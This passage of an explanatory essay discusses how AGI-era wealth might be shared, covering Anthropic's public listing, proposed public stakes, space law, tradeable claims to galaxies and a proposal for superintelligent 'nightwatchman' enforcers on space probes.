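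Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own, and let those people vote on how to use the shareholders' rights. This works only for groups that already have money. At Anthropic's offer price, 1 percent of the company cost $15 billion, about as much as Malawi produces in a year. Norway's oil fund owns on average about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies. A 1.5 percent stake in Anthropic would be worth $22.5 billion, or $4,000 for every Norwegian.

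### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest share offering on record, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It sold about $81 billion of shares to the public at $83 each and another $26 billion privately to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. Trading opened at $111.50, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

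Anthropic's public offering covered only about 5.4 percent of the company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, says that up to 20 percent of those shares were for individual investors, or at most 1.1 percent of Anthropic. Anyone who bought $1,000 of them at the offer price had gained $343 when trading opened, though the shares soon fell back. Most people, including most Americans, didn't get any of these shares.

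The listing does let savers invest without going through a private fund. Before it, British savers could own a little of Anthropic only indirectly, through investment trusts such as Scottish Mortgage, which had 2.6 percent of its assets in the company, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. Once index funds add a company, millions of people with ordinary pensions own some of it without choosing to, and children with Trump Accounts would too. A public price also makes any proposed levy or donated stake easier to carry out, because nobody has to argue about what the shares are worth. And a listed company has to publish its accounts and risks, which helps outsiders see whether profits are becoming extreme.

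A listing changes much less about control. As Anthropic prepared to go public, it planned to give its founders shares with extra votes. A trust also controls who sits on its board. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* concluded that power would stay with the founders and the trust, however much stock other people bought. That may well be good for safety, since ordinary shareholders might press the company to move faster. But people who buy the stock get a claim on Anthropic's profits and hardly any say in what it builds.

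When AI companies go public, it can also become harder to share their wealth more widely later. Every pension fund that buys AI shares gains a reason to oppose a levy, and a politician who wanted to take half of Anthropic would have to justify it to teachers and nurses whose pensions hold the shares, as well as to billionaires. Bostrom hopes for this effect. For people who favour a large public stake, it is a reason to act before the shares are widely held.

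### What people outside the United States would get

OpenAI's fund and Sanders's fund would both pay Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's population. OpenAI's paper says that the solutions "must ultimately be global", but the 5 percent plan contains nothing for anyone abroad.

This is particularly awkward for Sanders. In a speech quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, he said that because AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, its wealth "must benefit humanity". People in Nigeria and Brazil also wrote some of the text that trained these models. If that is why the public deserves half of the shares, it is hard to see why the 96 percent of people who live outside the United States should get none.

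The levy would even take money from some foreigners. A British saver with £10,000 in Scottish Mortgage held about £260 of Anthropic before the listing, and the levy would have transferred half of that to a fund for Americans. A Norwegian or Japanese pension fund would lose in the same way.

If Sanders's fund split its $350 billion a year among everyone in the world, each person would get $42 a year, which is very little in Chicago and not much even in a poor village. If the money went only to the poorest billion people, each would get $350 a year, about a third of what someone at the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day lives on. American voters are unlikely to agree to either, but they might agree to share a smaller portion. Sharing a tenth of the yearly payment would cost each American about $100 and raise $35 billion, roughly a sixth of the official aid that rich countries gave in 2024.

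Other proposals would share AGI between countries from the start. Bostrom discusses two that take existing organisations as models:

- A "CERN for AGI" would be a laboratory that many governments own and run together, like the physics centre near Geneva. It could be fairer than an American project, but governments would have to pay for it, and it would be hard to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.
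- An "Intelsat for AGI" would copy the body that built the first worldwide satellite network. Member countries held shares, and their votes depended mostly on how much they invested and used the system, though one chamber gave every country a single vote. The United States dominated it at first and lost some of its power over time.

Intelsat is the more encouraging of the two, since it shows that a leading country will sometimes accept less control in return for other countries' money and cooperation. But it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a rival network, and it gave governments a share without promising their citizens anything.

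Bostrom also argues that in the most extreme futures, the original division of shares might hardly matter. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away one, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. A rich country could do the same by giving a fraction of 1 percent of its income as foreign aid. He doesn't rely on this argument, partly because nobody knows how generous people or governments will be after such a change, and partly because the possibility of charity won't do much to reassure a government that fears being left behind.

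Foreigners would therefore do better with a legal claim than with goodwill, and they need a stronger claim than Americans do. Alaskans could vote out the politicians who cut their dividend, and the cuts continued anyway. People in other countries couldn't vote in congressional elections. If an American fund is to include them, it should transfer their shares at the start to a separate trust outside the government's control, so that a later Congress couldn't take them back to balance its budget.

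## Dividing the resources of space directly

Even a large public stake in AI companies would leave the resources of space to whoever reached them first. Some proposals would therefore divide the light cone itself, giving people claims to parts of the reachable universe before anybody sets out, so that a company couldn't get everything just by launching the first ships.

### What space law allows

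Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. The treaty sets no distance limit, so the rule also covers the Andromeda galaxy.

Article II bans only "national" appropriation, so it is debatable whether the ban covers companies. *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026) suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones. But the treaty makes each government responsible for authorising and supervising what its companies do in space. If the United States recognised a company's title to an asteroid, other countries could reasonably call that indirect national appropriation.

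The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by treating the Moon's resources as the "common heritage of mankind" and committing its members to set up an international system to share the benefits of mining. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and none of the major spacefaring ones has ratified it, according to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a course text for lawyers. The agreement also applies only within the solar system.

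A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell whatever they extract from asteroids and other bodies in space, but disclaims any ownership of the bodies themselves. More than 50 countries, but not China or Russia, have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement from 2020 under which extracting resources doesn't in itself count as national appropriation. *One Small Step* (Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen, 2023) points out that the Accords do little to settle conflicts between scientists and miners, who may want the same ice on the Moon.

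The distinction between a place and what people dig out of it makes sense for a small mine, but not when mining uses up the whole place. If a company took Mercury apart to build mirrors, it would own every tonne it removed, and there would be no planet left for Article II to protect. The law also doesn't limit how much one company may extract, or require it to pay anyone else.

The United States now wants to settle space as well as mine it. In November 2026 President Trump proclaimed the solar system open to "the establishment of a permanent presence by American citizens" (White House, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space*, quoted in Salter). Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that Trump called space a frontier for all humanity but asserted America's right to settle it under American law.

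A country can apply its law inside a base without owning the ground underneath, so the proclamation doesn't necessarily break the treaty. A permanent base that kept everyone else away would come close to breaking it. Any country can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. If a leading space power did so, it would be a clear sign that a scramble had begun.

### Giving everyone a ticket

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann made an early proposal for dividing space in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They consider a future in which human skills have little economic value and capital earns extraordinary returns. They suggest that the least disruptive response may be a "one-time, gradual distribution of tradeable rights" to unclaimed resources in space. This would give capital to people who have none, without requiring anyone to give up what they already own.

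The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, develops the idea in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to avoid a race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept the space plan out of the main story because they worried that discussing which kind of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

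Critics and other readers describe the plan's main features as follows:

- Everyone gets a "ticket" worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe.
- People may sell their tickets for assets on Earth. The supplement considers a waiting period before sales, but treats even this as somewhat paternalistic.
- One option is to release a tenth of the resources immediately, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium, and so on.
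- A tenth of the resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically.
- Owners may not practise slavery or torture.

The staged release would need a more definite timetable. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, seven tenths of the resources would be available within 10 million years, before many galaxies had become unreachable. But the last tenth would not be released for 10 billion years, and by then more than four fifths of the galaxies now within reach would be unreachable. Ten releases spread evenly over a million years would avoid almost all of this loss.

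### Whether the rich would buy up the tickets

One critic of the epilogue, writing on a forum, would be grateful to get this future but objects to letting people sell their tickets. Someone who was rich before AGI could use that wealth to permanently buy other people's galaxies. If having more energy lets people live longer, the sellers would also be giving up part of their lifespans.

The critic compares the plan to voucher privatisation in Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade. The comparison is partly right. From October 1992, Russia issued about 148 million vouchers, one for nearly every citizen. People could exchange a voucher for shares, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year, and many people sold their vouchers for a few dollars.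 At $10 each, all the vouchers would have cost about $1.5 billion.

Cheap sales helped a few people end up with so much, but other causes mattered more. Managers and workers got most of the shares in their own firms on special terms, and the managers often took control. From 1995 the government also pledged its stakes in some of the best oil and metal companies to well-connected bankers in return for loans. The bankers then kept the companies after auctions they largely ran themselves. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented this, so who runs an auction of galaxies would matter as much as who sells.

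Czechoslovakia didn't let citizens sell their vouchers, but in the first round they handed about 70 percent of them to investment funds, and some fund managers looted the companies they came to control. A rule against selling does little good if owners can still sign over control.

People in *AI 2040* would be under less pressure to sell than Russians were in 1992. According to Alexander, the scenario includes a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, so recipients would not have to sell a galaxy to buy food. People whose governments paid no such dividend might still be tempted to sell.

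A commenter on the forum post *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people, but that depends on the price of a ticket. Today's billionaires, with about $16 trillion, could buy all 8.3 billion tickets at $1,900 each, but only 2 percent of them at $100,000 each. The danger of a buyout is therefore greatest just after people get their tickets, when nobody knows what they are worth.

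### Free sale, a waiting period and a ban

Suppose 100 people each receive one claim, and one of them is a rich investor. In the first year, 60 of the others would sell for $10,000. After 20 years of surveys, a claim is worth $1 million, and only 20 people still want to sell.

| Rule | Claims the investor ends up with | What each seller receives | People left without a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | 61 | $10,000 | 60 |
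| Sale after 20 years | 21 | $1 million | 20 |
| No sale | 1 | Nobody sells | 0 |

The waiting period prevents two thirds of the sales, and the remaining sellers get a hundred times as much. But it fails if the investor can pay $15,000 today for a promise to hand over a claim in 20 years. The law would have to void such promises, and a busy market in them would be an early sign that the rule wasn't working.

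The critic would go further and make the claims inalienable, so that owners could use them but never sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits.

A ban would prevent some sales that help both sides. Suppose each of the 20 people who would sell after 20 years could get only $200,000 worth of use from a claim, while the investor could get $1.2 million worth. A sale at $1 million would make the seller $800,000 better off and the investor $200,000 better off. Preventing all 20 sales would therefore lose $20 million in benefits.

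The critic doubts that many claims would lie idle, since owners could at least mine them and send the output home. But only about a tenth of the galaxies are close enough for anything to be sent back, so someone who planned to stay on Earth would have little use for the rest. A complete ban would also rule out Forethought's compromise over the Milky Way, because people with ordinary wants couldn't trade away their distant galaxies.

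A partial ban would keep most of the benefits of trade. An equal share could contain billions of stars, though a few would be plenty for a long and comfortable life. The law could forbid people to sell or give away their last thousand stars and let them trade the rest. Nobody could then sell the energy they needed to stay alive. But a few buyers could still end up with most of the universe, so this wouldn't satisfy someone whose main worry is the concentration of power.

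### Leaving distant regions for later

The critic also suggests leaving most of space unallocated. For now, people would divide only the region within 1,000 light years, and a later competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light years. If one round went badly, people could change the rules before the next.

This would keep almost everything open. The first region contains roughly 10 million stars, or one for every 800 people, and at most one part in 100 trillion of the stars within reach. But equal shells would be awkward to run. Reaching the limit would take 16.5 million rounds. Most of the shells between the Milky Way and Andromeda would be nearly empty, while a shell near the limit would hold more than 3,000 galaxies. Releasing the same number of galaxies in each round would be simpler.

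Later rounds would also reward people for multiplying. If 100 people are due equal shares and one of them makes 99 copies of herself, she and her copies get just over half of everything. The critic would count all the copies as one person. That deals with exact copies, but she could alter each copy slightly, or raise 99 children to agree with her.

Another solution is to fix each family's total share at the first round. Families would then gain nothing by copying, but people born into large families would get less through no fault of their own. Under any rule, somebody would have to count the population honestly, and a sudden rise just before a round would be a reason to suspect cheating.

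### The scramble before the cut-off

According to the critic, the supplement acknowledges that people who expect a division based on bargaining power would spend the crucial years competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce the danger. Giving each person one equal ticket helps, because a billionaire gets no more than anyone else. But if people can freely sell their tickets, much of the problem returns, since money made before AGI can be used to buy tickets afterwards.

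Reserving a tenth of the resources for altruists is meant to encourage better behaviour. If judges awarded it to 1 percent of the population and everyone shared the other nine tenths equally, each winner would get about 12 times as much as anybody else. With that much at stake, people would work out what impressed the judges and do it, whether or not it helped anyone. The critic also thinks that people who fear permanent inequality are more likely to pile up wealth than to behave well in the hope of a prize.

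Countries and companies might not wait for a division. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought warns that grabbing unowned resources in the solar system could make one country's or company's temporary technological lead permanent. In a share sale filing that Salter quotes, SpaceX has already described plans for factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar materials. Whoever builds such factories first could expand much faster than rivals who still had to launch all their materials from Earth.

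In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States might then be able to lock its rivals out of space, though they could fight back by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but refrain from using it.

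A ticket to another galaxy is worth little to someone whose ships can't leave Earth. Any agreement on tickets should therefore guarantee access to launches and limit what anyone may take from the solar system in the meantime.

### When an owner becomes a ruler

Owning the matter in space can turn into power over people. If one owner settled a galaxy of 100 billion stars with 10 billion people around each, 10^21 people would be living on that owner's property. Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* worry about owners who would create new life to worship them, and about religious or secular fanatics who would impose one doctrine.

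The rules against slavery and torture would prevent some of the worst cases, but they are hard to define. According to the supplement, setting their precise bounds might take "non-trivial reflection" by a superintelligence. Brainwashing is even harder to define. In response to these concerns, one of the scenario's authors said that AIs might be wise enough to solve such problems, but admitted that making them that wise may be very difficult and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

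Another commenter defends a policy of live and let live, arguing that Europe's religious wars suggest fighting over whose values should win is worse, and that settlers would probably not keep the same dogma for more than a few hundred years. A critic answers that somebody will ask an AI to keep them faithful, and that others will do the same to prove their own loyalty. This is a serious reply because beliefs have usually drifted as one generation replaced another, and an AI that never died or changed its mind could prevent that drift.

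A right to leave would help, but not much if the nearest large galaxy with a different owner was 2.5 million light years away. The law could instead require each owner to set aside some stars in every galaxy for people who wanted to go. It could also separate ownership from government, so that an owner kept the income from a galaxy while the people born there chose who ruled them.

### Enforcing the rules between galaxies

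If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years. They might then prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the expense of a distant war to somebody else. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the proposed solution is to prevent violations locally, because punishment would come too late. The idea comes from the *AI 2040* supplement, and works like this:

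1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and enforces their contracts.
2. The nightwatchman stays more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It may have to monitor every large factory and every new superintelligence.
3. No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman.
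4. The nightwatchman stops settlers from seizing other people's resources, causing astronomical suffering or doing anything that could destroy the universe. It can also stop them from wasting whole stars to speed up their probes in a race for territory.

The nightwatchmen could also make trade between galaxies possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to spend resources on producing happiness, and Andy in Andromeda agrees to run copies of Earl in return. Without enforcement, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he learned that Andy had cheated.

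A nightwatchman could also enforce a ban on selling claims, but Forethought wants to keep the nightwatchman's powers narrow. Nightwatchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If each of 10^21 stars had one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, about a billion would fail. If they all used the same design, a single bug could affect every colony. Using many designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one was flawed.

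Forethought would let people vote to change the rules in every star system. But people in about nine tenths of the galaxies could never send a vote back to Earth, so whoever wrote the original rules would have far more influence than most people living under them. Someone who objects to one group of investors owning the light cone should object at least as strongly to one group secretly writing these rules.

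Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. It also suggests that they could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, though nobody could then prevent terrible suffering inside any of them.

The forum post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests a treaty between the United States and China, centred on a similar system, to avoid an all-out race to superintelligence. If the treaty came at the height of that race, the two governments might have only a year or two to agree on the system's powers. They could settle the rules for Earth first and hold back the probes until everyone else has had a say, because waiting would lose very little.
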